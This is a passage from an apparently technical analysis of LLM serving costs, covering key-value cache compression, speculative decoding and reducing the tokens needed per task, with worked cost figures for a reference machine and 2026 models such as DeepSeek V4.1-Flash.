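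This method requires more arithmetic because each head now works with vectors of 512 numbers instead of 128. Attention takes about 8 million FLOP per cached token instead of 2 million, which is 114 FLOP per byte of cache, compared with 8 for the grouped design. The reference machine can do about 560 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte, so memory is still the limit, but arithmetic could become the limit if the cache were much smaller.

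### Sliding windows and fixed-size memories

In a layer with a sliding window, each token attends only to the most recent tokens, 128 in DeepSeek's recent models. The machine deletes older keys and values, so this part of the cache stops growing. Information from further back can still move forward by one window per layer, which in theory gives 40 layers a reach of 5,120 tokens. DeepSeek cites earlier work that found that the effective reach is much shorter. A model that has to use a fact from the start of a long context therefore needs some layers that can attend further back.

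Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with one table of fixed size. In the simplest version, each head keeps a matrix S and updates it at every token:

S ← S + k vᵀ

output = qᵀ S

Here k, v and q are the token's key, value and query. With 128 numbers per vector, S holds 16,384 numbers however long the context is. An ordinary cache holds 256 numbers per token, so it is larger than S after 64 tokens. But only 128 keys can be perpendicular to one another in 128 dimensions. With more keys than that, a query for one token also retrieves parts of other tokens' values, so recall is less exact.

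Hybrid models therefore mix linear layers with ordinary ones. If one layer in four keeps a full cache, the memory that grows with the context falls to a quarter, but the model can look up an exact earlier phrase only through those layers.

### Reading only part of the cache

Learned sparse attention picks out the cache entries that matter for the current token and reads only those. A small additional network, the indexer, makes the selection. *DeepSeek-V4* gives its score for token t and entry s as

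score (t, s) = Σ w_h × ReLU (q_h · k_s)

The sum runs over the indexer's heads h. Each head has a short query vector q_h and a weight w_h, both computed from the current token. The key k_s is a vector of 128 numbers stored for each entry s. ReLU sets negative values to zero. V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, then reads the 1,024 entries with the highest scores, and V4-Flash reads 512.

This saves reading but not storage, because a later token may need any of the other entries. If the reference machine read only a tenth of each cache, it would still have room for just 142 long requests, but a step would take 9.4 milliseconds instead of 23.4, so throughput would rise 2.5-fold. Even if reading caches took no time, throughput would only triple, because the machine would still read all the weights for only 142 requests.

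Attending to only some of the stored entries also reduces the compute needed for prefill. For a 100,000-token prompt, the weights need 6.4 PFLOP and ordinary attention adds 12.5. If each token attends to 512 selected entries and a window of 128, attention takes about 0.5 PFLOP. The indexer adds between 0.3 and 2.5 PFLOP, depending on how many layers run their own indexer. The total falls by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6, from 18.9 PFLOP to between 7 and 9.5.

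### What the models of 2026 store

V4 combines sparse attention with merging. In half of its layers, the model stores one entry for every 4 tokens and reads only a selection of the entries. Each entry is a weighted average of 8 neighbouring tokens, with learned weights, so adjacent entries overlap. In most of the other layers, the model merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. It also keeps a window of the 128 most recent tokens unmerged to preserve their detail.

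At a million tokens of context, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of the one in DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and about 2 percent of what grouped-query attention with 8 sets of keys and values would need. If grouped-query attention takes 250 kB per token, V4-Pro takes about 5 kB. V4-Flash takes about 3.5 kB, calculated from its layer settings.

V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, needs 890 bytes. Its settings show where that number comes from:

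- A cache entry has 512 numbers of 4 bits, which take up 256 bytes, plus 32 bytes of scale factors.
- The indexer's key for that entry takes up another 68 bytes, which makes 356 in all.
- Only 4 of the 40 layers create such entries. Three of them, in the first half of the model, store one entry for every two tokens. The fourth, in the second half, stores one for every token.
- The total per token is 3 × 356 / 2 + 356 = 890 bytes.

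The first two layers use only a window. The other 34 reuse entries from an earlier layer, and 30 of them also reuse its selection of 512 entries. The remaining four make a new selection, but only from 16,384 candidates that an earlier indexer chose. DeepSeek calculates that increasing the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the arithmetic per output token by only a quarter.

V4.1-Flash merges fewer tokens than V4 does, so most of its extra saving comes from sharing the cache between layers and storing each number in fewer bits. Neighbouring layers must have been storing much the same information.

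| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 328 kB | 33 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and the reference case | 70 kB | 7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | about 5 kB | 0.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | about 3.5 kB | 0.35 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 0.89 kB | 0.09 GB |

The figures leave out the windows, which add a few megabytes per request at any context length.

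Layer sharing also reduces the computation needed for prefill. The second half of V4.1-Flash builds its shared entries from the output of the first half, so only the last 128 tokens of the prompt have to pass through the second half. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode.

It is hard to tell how much this design reduces capability. Before fine-tuning, V4.1-Flash scores 45.2 percent on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, which is about the same as V4-Flash (44.7) but below V4-Pro (51.5). The finished model solves 74.2 percent of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks for agents, compared with 54.4 for V4-Flash and 62.7 for V4-Pro. But V4.1-Flash has almost twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. The cache is not the only difference between the models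 in any of these comparisons. The results show that a model with a very small cache can be good at long tasks, but not how much better it would be with a larger one.

### Fewer bits per number

An operator can round the numbers in a trained model's cache, as with its weights. KIVI, a method from 2024, stored each number in the keys and values in 2 bits. It gave keys one scale factor per channel and values one per token, because unusually large numbers in keys tend to sit in the same few channels.

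A cache grows while the model is running, so the software must compress each vector as soon as it appears. *TurboQuant* (2025) distinguishes online methods, which work immediately on any data, from methods that need extensive preparation and are therefore poorly suited to caches. *PolyKV* (2026), a paper on sharing one compressed cache among several agents, explains how TurboQuant works. TurboQuant multiplies each vector by a random rotation, after which the coordinates follow nearly the same bell curve whatever the original vector was. It then rounds each coordinate to the nearest of a few values computed in advance for that curve. With 3 bits, and coordinates scaled to a variance of 1, there are eight such values: ±0.245, ±0.756, ±1.344 and ±2.152, so a coordinate of 0.6 becomes 0.756.

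With b bits per number, no method can guarantee a mean squared error below 4^(−b) of the vector's squared length. TurboQuant's error is at most 2.7 times that limit, and at 3 bits it is about twice the limit (0.03 against 0.016). Each extra bit cuts the limit to a quarter, so a method that reached the limit could match TurboQuant's error with about 0.5 to 0.7 fewer bits per number. That would shrink a 3-bit cache by only a sixth to a quarter. As with weights, a much smaller cache would require accepting larger errors or changing the model.

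DeepSeek chose the second route for V4.1-Flash and rounded the main cache to 4 bits during the last phase of training. With the scale factors, each number takes 4.5 bits, a little over half of what the 8-bit cache in V4 needed. DeepSeek reports only marginal losses, but it kept the windows at 8 bits because they proved sensitive to rounding. The chips expand the 4-bit numbers before computing attention, so this format saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

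### Dropping and merging tokens

Software can also delete cached tokens that seem unimportant. Common rules keep the most recent tokens, the first few (which draw a lot of attention whatever they contain), or those that have drawn the most attention so far. But a token's importance depends on queries that haven't arrived yet. An agent may read a port number in a configuration file on its third turn and first need it on its eightieth, long after a rule based on past attention has deleted it.

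In *The risk of KV cache compression*, Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026) study how small the damage from compression can be. They consider methods that keep K tokens and reweight each one, and measure the mean squared change in attention's output over later queries. They prove that once attention is sharp enough to pick out a single token, a method with no information about later queries cannot guarantee a better result than keeping tokens at random, however redundant the cache is. Random sampling is a poor method because halving the typical error requires keeping four times as many tokens.

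The proof requires vectors with at least 10 × ln K numbers, which is 92 for 10,000 retained tokens, so a head's 128-number vectors are long enough. The proof concerns the worst case, and Haverbeck and colleagues point out that simple rules often work well in practice, which suggests that real caches contain a lot of redundancy.

A method can shrink the cache much further when the kinds of queries to come are known in advance. If a context consists of a few facts among filler and every later query concerns those facts, a small cache is enough, but if a query may depend on any of the tokens, almost nothing can be removed. Agents are often closer to the second case, because neither the user nor the software can predict which part of a log or a file will matter later.

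Merging similar tokens loses less information than deleting some of them. Suppose three tokens get equal attention and have values of 0, 2 and 7, so the output is their average, 3. Deleting the first changes the output to 4.5. If the first two have the same key, the software can replace them with one token of value 1 that counts twice, and the output stays at 3. If their keys are only similar, the merged token is accurate for only some queries. V4 also merges entries, but it learns to work with the averages during training.

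### How small a cache can be in theory

No method can keep the cache from growing with the context on every possible input. Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, prove this for any algorithm that approximates attention to within a fixed percentage, with a probability of at least 90 percent. For n tokens and vectors of d numbers, it needs memory on the order of

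d × min (n, e^d) bits

With d at 128, e^d is far larger than any context, so the bound is n × d.

In the proof, Alice has a table of n × d random bits and stores each row as the value of one token. The tokens' keys point in nearly perpendicular directions, which Bob knows in advance. Alice sends Bob the contents of the algorithm's memory. To read a bit, Bob enters a query in the direction of the key for that bit's row, long enough that almost all the attention falls on that token, and reads the bit from the output. At 100,000 tokens, a query about 29 times as long as the key is enough. Because Bob can recover any bit this way, the memory can't be much smaller than the table.

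The bound also applies to sparse attention. Each query in the proof uses only one token, but the memory must hold all of them because Alice doesn't know which one Bob will ask for. Haris and Onak also prove a bound on time. An algorithm that fixes in advance which keys to compare with which queries needs time proportional to n × d for the last token in the worst case. DeepSeek's indexer selects keys after processing the data, but its first pass still scores every entry, so its work also grows with the context, though much more slowly than full attention's.

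These results allow more compression than they seem to. The table holds one bit for each number in the values, while an ordinary cache uses 16 bits for each number in both the keys and the values, or 32 times as much in total. A bound on the order of magnitude doesn't rule out savings of that size. The bound also covers inputs made of random bits, and text is much more predictable. Most importantly, it applies to algorithms that imitate a given attention function, but a developer can train a different model that does the same tasks with less memory, as DeepSeek did when it let 38 layers share four sets of entries.

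### Reusing, moving and summarising the context

Operators can cut the cost of caches without changing the model, most commonly through prefix reuse. The operator stores the cache of a prompt, and when another request begins with the same text, the machine loads the cache instead of computing it again. The machine must still compute everything from the first differing token onward, so changing a date at the top of a prompt can make nearly all of the stored cache useless.

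Windows complicate prefix reuse because they differ at every position. If DeepSeek stored V4's window entries for every token, they would take about eight times as much disk space as the merged entries. Recomputing them exactly from the merged entries means processing the last 128 tokens once for every layer, or about 5,500 tokens for V4-Flash, which DeepSeek found took too much computation in production. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek keeps the windows in ordinary memory for a few minutes and the rest of the cache on disk for at least 72 hours. When a window is missing, the machine recomputes an approximation from only the last 128 tokens. DeepSeek reports negligible losses from this, and the stored cache is an eighth the size of V4-Flash's.

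Smaller caches are also faster to move. A 50 GB/s link takes 0.14 seconds to load the reference case's 7 GB and less than 2 milliseconds to load V4.1-Flash's 89 MB. Processing a 100,000-token prompt from scratch takes the reference machine about half a second. With the smaller cache, an operator can move an agent's cache out of memory during even a short tool call and load it back without a noticeable delay.

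Agents that run at the same time can share a prefix too. Suppose 20 agents work on the same code base, with 80,000 tokens in common and 20,000 each of their own. If the machine stores the common part once, each agent takes up an average of 1.7 GB instead of 7, and four times as many fit. The chips can also read the common part once for all the agents, but only if the software processes them together.

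As a last resort, an agent can shorten the context itself by replacing 100,000 tokens of history with a 5,000-token summary. In the reference case, writing the summary costs about half a cent, and later tokens cost $0.05 per million instead of $1.09. The savings cover the cost of the summary after about 5,300 further tokens. When DeepSeek tested V4 on web research, it used a harsher version that discards the history. But summarizing loses information, as deleting tokens does, and the model has to predict which details it will need. With a cache as small as V4.1-Flash's, summarizing would save little at 100,000 tokens, so an operator would have less reason to take that risk.

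### Where compressed contexts fail

Developers often test long contexts by planting one fact in a long text and asking the model for it. A model with a damaged cache can pass this test and still fail at tasks that need many lookups, because small error rates add up over a long task, as they do with compressed weights. Other tasks need most of the context at once. To find the supplier that appears most often in 3,000 invoices, a model that reads 512 entries per layer has to work through the invoices in stages and keep count.

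At a million tokens, V4-Pro scores 83.5 on MRCR, which tests retrieval from the context, but 62.0 on CorpusQA, which is closer to real use. Claude Opus 4.6 (92.9 and 71.7) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (76.3 and 53.8) show almost the same gap, so compression may not be the cause. Their developers don't publish the cache designs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a small cache from the difficulty of the task.

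V4-Pro also scores much lower without reasoning, getting only 44.7 on MRCR and 35.6 on CorpusQA. If a compressed cache makes a model reason for longer to reach the same score, part of the saving disappears. DeepSeek warns that V4.1-Flash could select the wrong entries, or reconstruct a window badly, in situations that its tests don't cover.

### The gain in the reference case

If the reference model's cache shrinks to a quarter of its size, or 17.5 kB per token, 571 requests of 100,000 tokens each fit into memory instead of 142. The machine still reads its full memory in 23.4 milliseconds, so throughput rises fourfold and the cost falls to $0.27 per million tokens.

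Arithmetic now takes up more than half of the step. The memory holds 57 million cached tokens, and attention needs 8 million FLOP for each, which takes 12.7 milliseconds in total. The arithmetic for the weights adds 1.0 millisecond. If the cache shrinks further and the arithmetic per cached token stays the same, arithmetic becomes the limit once the cache is about 7 times smaller than in the reference case. If the chips have to compute attention with 16-bit numbers, at half the speed, arithmetic becomes the limit once the cache is 3.5 times smaller, so the fourfold smaller cache brings only a 3.5-fold gain.

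Going further therefore requires sparse attention or merging, which reduce arithmetic as well as memory. The last two rows of the table give the reference model a cache like V4-Pro's or V4.1-Flash's, with the same selection of entries:

| Cache per token | Requests with 100,000 tokens | Time per step | Throughput | Cost per million output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 kB (reference case) | 142 | 23.4 ms | 1 | $1.09 |
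| 17.5 kB, all of it read | 571 | 23.4 ms | 4× | $0.27 |
| 5 kB, sparse | 2,000 | 10.6 ms | about 30× | $0.035 |
| 0.89 kB, sparse | about 11,000 | 22 ms | about 80× | $0.013 |

These gains are upper bounds. Larger batches send more data between the chips that hold the experts, and with 11,000 requests that traffic alone could take up to 18 milliseconds per step. The last row also assumes that a model with 61 layers could work with as few shared entries as V4.1-Flash uses for its 40 layers.

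In the last row, arithmetic on the weights accounts for $0.012 of the $0.013, so an even smaller cache would save almost nothing at this context length. Other changes save more once the cache is small. With the 5 kB cache, weights make up three quarters of what the machine reads, and 2-bit weights would raise throughput 1.8-fold instead of 1.25-fold. With the 0.89 kB cache, halving the active parameters would nearly halve the cost, whereas it saves nothing in the reference case.

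Most of this reduction has already been made, so it doesn't count toward how much further costs can fall. An operator whose model still has a 70 kB cache can gain a factor of 10 or more by moving to a design like V4-Pro's, but that only brings the model up to 2026 practice. For models of about a trillion parameters, V4-Pro's cache is the right baseline. Moving from there to V4.1-Flash's design would cut the cost of output by a factor of up to 2.7 at 100,000 tokens and up to 5 at a million. Network traffic may offset some of that gain, and nobody has published a test of such a small cache in a model of this size. A reasonable estimate of the remaining factor at 100,000 tokens is 1.0 to 2.7, most likely about 1.7. For a model that already has V4.1-Flash's cache, it is at most 1.1. A design that skips half the layers during prefill could still cut the cost of prefill by a factor of 1.5 to 2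 for most large models.

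## Producing several tokens per step

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. In the reference case at 100,000 tokens of context, arithmetic, including attention, takes only about 3.4 of the 23.4 milliseconds in a step. A drafter that needs little compute guesses the next few tokens, and the full model checks all the guesses in one step. If several guesses are right, one pass through memory yields several tokens. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced the method in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) independently presented it.

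### Drafting and checking

The full model can check several drafted tokens in parallel, as it does with a prompt in prefill. Each round has four steps:

1. The drafter writes k tokens, drawing each one from its own probabilities q.
2. The full model computes its probabilities p for all k positions and the one after them, in a single pass.
3. Working from left to right, the software accepts each drafted token x with probability min (1, p(x) / q(x)).
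4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining drafts and draws a replacement in proportion to max (0, p − q). If it accepts all k drafts, it draws one more token from p.

Suppose the drafter gives "table" a probability of 70 percent and "counter" 30, while the full model gives each 50. The software always accepts a drafted "counter" but accepts a drafted "table" five times in seven, so "table" comes out 50 percent of the time. In 20 percent of all cases, the software rejects a drafted "table" and replaces it with "counter", the only token to which the drafter gave too low a probability, which raises "counter" from 30 to 50 percent.

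The same holds for any p and q. A token x comes out as an accepted draft with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x) / q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). It comes out as a replacement with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). These probabilities add up to p(x), so a bad drafter slows generation but doesn't change the output distribution.

On real machines, rounding in the arithmetic still changes some answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested the method in vLLM, a widely used serving program. With speculation, the answers were on average slightly longer in some tests and slightly shorter in others, but their average length also varied when only the batch size changed.

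### Tokens per step

The acceptance rate a is the sum of min (p, q) over all tokens, or 0.8 in the example. If it is the same at every position, a round always yields one token, yields a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on:

expected tokens per step = 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this gives 3.36 tokens. Longer drafts can't raise the average above 1 / (1 − a), which is 5 here. The full model computes five positions to get those 3.36 tokens, so it does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token as it would without drafts.

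Drafting also takes time. If drafting one token takes a fraction c of a full step, the speed-up is the expected number of tokens divided by 1 + k × c. At c = 0.05, an expected 3.36 tokens gives a speed-up of 2.8. A more accurate drafter can therefore be a worse choice if it is slower. When Leviathan and colleagues sped up a translation model with 11 billion parameters, a drafter with 800 million parameters reached 82 percent acceptance and a speed-up of 1.7, while one with 77 million reached 75 percent acceptance and a speed-up of 3.4.

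### Where the drafts come from

The original drafter was a separate small model, an approach that works best when the full model is much larger. Liu and colleagues paired Llama 3 70B with a 1-billion-parameter drafter that took 12.5 percent as long per pass as the full model. With 75 percent acceptance and three drafted tokens, the formula gives a speed-up of 2.0. For Qwen3-8B, a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter reached 81 percent acceptance but took about 37.5 percent as long per pass as the full model, so the formula gives a speed-up of only 1.4.

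A separate drafter also needs its own key-value cache. The 0.6-billion-parameter drafter's cache takes 115 kB per token of context, more than the 70 kB per token for the reference model's cache. With that drafter, the reference machine would have room for 54 long requests instead of 142, unless the drafter attended only to recent text.

Multi-token prediction avoids most of this overhead. The developer trains the model together with an extra layer that predicts a further token from the model's internal vectors. EAGLE, a family of drafters, uses a similar layer trained after the model is finished. On Llama 3.1 8B, an EAGLE drafter adds only 3 percent to the cache.

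Many models ship with only one such layer, trained mainly to predict the first drafted token, and the software runs it repeatedly to draft several. Liu and colleagues measured acceptance rates of 92, 68 and 38 percent at the first three positions for GLM-4.5-Air on hard science questions. *GLM-5* (2026) describes addressing this by training three prediction layers that share one set of parameters. With four drafting steps, this yielded 2.76 tokens per step on the developer's private prompts, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

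Drafts can also come from text already in the context. The software looks for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and proposes whatever followed them there. This takes almost no computation and works well for editing code, where most of the output repeats the input. Liu and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to twice EAGLE's with five drafted tokens and a large overlap between input and output. On most other work, this method did worse than a trained drafter.

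Parallel drafters fill in a whole block of tokens in one pass, so a long draft takes about as long to produce as a short one. *DFlash* (2026) reports average speed-ups on Qwen3 models of 4.9 times when the model always picks its most likely token and 4.1 times with random sampling. Both speed-ups are more than twice EAGLE-3's at the same drafting budget, but they were measured in research software. *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026) reports smaller speed-ups in vLLM, which is better optimised: 2.59 times for a parallel drafter and 1.48 times for EAGLE-3 on Llama 3 8B.

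These drafters predict the token at each position independently of those they choose for the others, which *XPress* (2026) identifies as their weakness. If "of course" and "no problem" are equally likely, the draft may read "of problem". DSpark, a drafter that DeepSeek has used to serve V4, adds a small sequential part after the parallel one. According to *Exstill* (2026), DSpark also uses the expected acceptance and the load on the machine to set how many tokens to check for each request.

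### One user or a full machine

Most published speed-ups are for a machine that serves one request at a time, and they shrink as the batch grows. *AgentSpec* (2026) measured this for a coding agent. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports results from a production system with heavily tuned software.

| Test | One request at a time | Large batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, EAGLE on Llama 3.1 8B | 1.73× | 1.21× at 128 requests |
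| Liu and colleagues, EAGLE on Llama 3 70B | 1.96× | 1.72× at 32 requests |
| *AgentSpec*, EAGLE-3 on Qwen3-8B | over 2.5× | below 1× above 32 requests |
| *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale*, EAGLE on Llama | | 1.4 to 2× |

The large-batch results disagree partly because the software and workloads differ. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, 2026) shows why the gain also varies on a single server. Batch size rises with the number of requests arriving per second, so speculative decoding helps least in busy hours, which largely determine how many chips an operator needs.

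Drafting a tree of several alternatives for each position makes the speedup depend more on batch size. On Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues went from 2.25 to 2.92 tokens per step by checking 21 candidates instead of 3. This helped with a single user, but in a batch of 64 requests the tree was slower than no speculation.

Long contexts preserve more of the gain. In *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-30B with prompts of about 32,000 tokens. Checking four positions lengthened a step by a smaller proportion than it did with short prompts, at every batch size up to 24, the largest that fit in memory.

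### When drafting stops paying

Drafting k tokens per step speeds up generation if it lengthens the step by less than (a + a² + … + a^k) times the length of an ordinary step, where a is the chance that a drafted token is accepted if all those before it were (Lan, 2026, *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models*). With a = 0.8 and k = 4, the sum is 2.36, so drafting is faster as long as the new step takes less than 3.36 times as long as an ordinary one.

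In the reference case at 100,000 tokens of context, checking five positions takes about 17 milliseconds of arithmetic, which fits within the 23.4 milliseconds of reading. Before accounting for drafting, throughput can therefore rise by the full factor of 3.36, and the cost falls from $1.09 to $0.32 per million tokens. Each user also gets about 144 tokens a second instead of 43, so the operator no longer has to run small batches to offer fast output. If the chips have to compute attention with 16-bit numbers, the arithmetic takes 33 milliseconds and throughput rises by a factor of 2.4 instead.

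At 2,000 tokens of context, the arithmetic on the weights takes 12.7 milliseconds per position, so five positions take 63 milliseconds and the gain falls to a factor of about 1.24. Attention adds another 16 milliseconds, which cancels the remaining gain. Drafting a single token works better, with a gain of 1.66, or 1.33 with attention included. On a machine already limited by arithmetic, drafting four tokens cuts throughput by a third, because the machine computes five positions for every 3.36 tokens it produces.

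Shrinking the cache uses up the same spare arithmetic as speculation. The next table applies both to the reference case at 100,000 tokens, using the cache designs from the previous section and an acceptance rate of 80 percent:

| Cache per token | Arithmetic per position | Gain with one draft | Gain with four drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 kB (reference case) | 3.4 ms | 1.8× | 3.4× |
| 17.5 kB, all of it read | 13.7 ms | 1.5× | 1.15× |
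| 5 kB, sparse | at least 3.6 ms | up to 1.8× | up to 2.0× |
| 0.89 kB, sparse | 22 ms | 0.9× | 0.7× |

An estimate that multiplies the full gain from a smaller cache by the full gain from speculation therefore counts the same idle arithmetic twice.

Erdil points out that speculative decoding doesn't reduce the cost of network bandwidth either. Rejected draft tokens still travel to the experts and back, so with four draft tokens the traffic per output token rises by about half.

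### Extra experts in small batches

In a mixture-of-experts model, the drafted tokens may need experts that the current token doesn't. Ranjan and colleagues found that on Kimi K2.5, four consecutive tokens use about 23 of the 384 experts in a layer, compared with 8 for one token. With random routing they would use 31, but neighbouring tokens share about 30 percent of their experts.

For a single user, checking three drafts therefore means reading 2.9 times as many expert weights. At 80 percent acceptance, the step yields 2.95 tokens, so speculation would save almost nothing if reading experts took up the whole step. But on Qwen3-235B with 8-bit weights, checking four positions took only 1.12 times as long as an ordinary step, rather than the 1.9 times expected from the number of bytes read. One reason is that attention layers use memory bandwidth poorly at a batch size of one, so the experts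 take up a smaller share of the time than of the bytes. Better attention software would speed up plain decoding too, which would remove part of this advantage.

The result also depends on whether the software reads an expert once for all the tokens that need it. On an Apple chip, Lan tested a program that processes each token's experts separately, and plain decoding was fastest on 33 of 37 prompts.

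In the reference case with 142 long requests, the batch already uses 95 percent of the experts, so checking draft tokens requires reading almost no additional expert weights. In the fast-output example with 39 requests, the batch uses 56 percent. Checking five positions per request would raise that to as much as 98 percent and lengthen the step from 11.7 to 15 milliseconds. The gain would then be a factor of about 2.6 instead of 3.36.

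### How far acceptance can rise

Even a perfect drafter can't predict a random choice. Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, prove a limit for drafters that propose a fixed tree of candidates and know the full model's probabilities exactly. For a large tree of P candidates,

expected tokens per step ≈ ln P / μ

where μ is the average entropy of the next token, calculated with natural logarithms. An entropy of μ corresponds to a choice among e^μ equally likely tokens, and a tree that branches e^μ ways at each level and has P entries is ln P / μ levels deep.

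Pankratov and Alistarh measured an average entropy of 0.68 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.15 for Llama 3.3 70B. With 60 candidates, their formula gives 6 tokens per step for the smaller model and 27 for the larger. Doubling the number of candidates to 120 adds only one token per step for the smaller model. EAGLE-3 reaches about half the theoretical limit, mainly because a real drafter has to estimate the probabilities. The proof assumes that the uncertainty at each position doesn't depend on the text before it, which Pankratov and Alistarh concede is unrealistic. It also assumes that checking 60 candidates takes no extra time, which is roughly true when a machine serves one user but false when it is fully loaded.

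Better choices about when to draft could also help in large batches, because the model would check fewer tokens that it then rejects. Liu and colleagues simulated a system with perfect advance information about whether EAGLE or copied text would do better at each position, and how many tokens the model would accept. On Llama 3.1 8B, it gave speed-ups of up to 4.9 times, and up to 2.2 times the speed-up of the best fixed method. A real system would have to predict both and would gain less.

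### Models that write many tokens at once

A diffusion language model starts with a block of blank positions and fills in some of them in each pass until the block is complete. It can make the same "of problem" mistake as a parallel drafter, but it has no full model to check its guesses and restore the distribution of an ordinary model.

Using fewer passes therefore makes the model faster but lowers quality. Writing 32 tokens in 4 passes takes half as long as writing them in 8, but the model finalizes twice as many tokens in each pass. A claimed speed-up means little unless the benchmark score was measured with the same number of passes, and the fair comparison with an ordinary model is the cost per correct solution.

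Diffusion also needs far more arithmetic, because each pass computes every position in the block. Suppose a diffusion model of the reference model's size writes 32 tokens in 8 passes. For 142 requests with 100,000 tokens of context, each pass takes about 109 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the block takes 0.87 seconds. Plain decoding writes 32 tokens in 0.75 seconds, and speculative decoding with four drafts could write them in 0.22 seconds. Diffusion has an advantage when a machine serves few requests and has spare computing capacity, so it is more promising for making answers faster than for making them cheaper. Using diffusion only in the drafter, as DFlash does, keeps much of the speed and leaves the output distribution unchanged.

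### What is standard in 2026

Drafting several tokens is now common. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) notes that frontier models ship with the extra prediction layers, and Ranjan and colleagues call three drafted tokens a common production setting. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) measured a service in which two drafted tokens yielded a median of 2.4 to 2.6 tokens per step, though throughput rose by less. DeepSeek has moved beyond single-token drafts for V4. *Exstill* cites a 60 to 85 percent gain in speed per user from DSpark at the same total throughput, which makes answers faster but doesn't by itself make them cheaper.

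Adding speculation to the reference case could gain an operator a factor of about 2.5 at long context, but that would only match 2026 practice. With a cache like V4-Pro's, the machine can compute about three positions in the time it takes to read memory. Two drafts at 80 percent acceptance yield 2.44 tokens from those three positions. A drafter with perfect acceptance would yield 3, only 1.23 times as many.

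Producing several tokens per step could therefore reduce the cost of output at long context on a full machine by a further factor of most likely about 1.1, with a reasonable range of 1.0 to 1.25. For fast output in small batches, where more arithmetic capacity is idle, the factor is most likely about 1.3, with a range of 1.1 to 1.8. The method does not reduce the cost of prefill.

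## Finishing a task with fewer tokens

Users pay for finished work, and the cost-of-pass from the section on past prices measures what that work costs. With the number of tokens made explicit, the formula is

cost per solved task = tokens per attempt × price per token / success rate

provided that the user can detect a failure and try again. Suppose model A charges $5 per million tokens, uses 20,000 per attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time. A solved task costs 12.5 cents. Model B charges only $2 per million, but it uses 60,000 tokens and succeeds 60 percent of the time, so a solved task costs 20 cents.

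Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 has list prices 40 percent below those of the larger Opus 4.8, but it cost more per task on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) puts its cost at $2.29 per task at the highest setting. Opus 4.8 cost about $1.97 and scored two or three points higher, according to The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*. If both models had the same mix of input and output, Sonnet 5 used about 1.9 times as many tokens.

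The amount of text in a token also varies between models. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure that Opus 4.7 may split the same text into up to 35 percent more tokens than earlier models. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 percent more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices. The new way of splitting text could explain most of that increase.

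In the reference case, halving the tokens more than halves the cost, because the model also reads a shorter context on average. The agent from the section on the cache starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 in each of 100 turns. If it finishes in 50 turns instead, it writes half as many tokens and its average context falls from about 60,000 tokens to 35,000, so its output costs 3.4 times less. With a cache as small as V4.1-Flash's, most of the cost is arithmetic on the weights, so halving the tokens only about halves the cost.

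### Why reasoning models write at length

A model does a nearly fixed amount of computation per token. In the reference case, applying the weights takes 64 billion operations, spread over 61 layers that run in sequence. A long chain of dependent steps doesn't fit into one pass through the layers, so the model has to write intermediate results as tokens and read them back.

Reinforcement learning lengthens these notes. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the behaviour that led to right answers more likely. Checking a result or trying a second method raises the chance of a right answer. If the reward doesn't depend on length, training never favours stopping early.

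Developers can add a length penalty to the reward. In this invented example, a right answer earns 1 point, and the model loses a small amount for every thousand tokens it writes:

| Attempt | Chance of a right answer | Average reward, no penalty | Penalty of 0.01 | Penalty of 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy problem, 2,000 tokens | 98% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Easy problem, 10,000 tokens | 99% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
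| Hard problem, 2,000 tokens | 10% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Hard problem, 30,000 tokens | 60% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

With the smaller penalty, the model learns to answer easy problems briefly and still works through hard ones. The larger penalty makes the reward for guessing at the hard problem higher than the reward for solving it. Applying the penalty only to right answers avoids this in this example, because the reward is then 0.24 for the long attempt and about 0.10 for the guess.

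Another method is to sample many solutions to each problem, keep the shortest correct one and fine-tune the model on the solutions kept. On hard problems the shortest correct solution may be a lucky guess, so the developer has to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

Early stopping works without retraining the model. Software ends the reasoning once the provisional answer stops changing. This usually risks missing a later correction, but when a model answers a question nine times and takes the majority answer, the software can safely stop once five answers agree. The remaining attempts, up to four, can't change the result.

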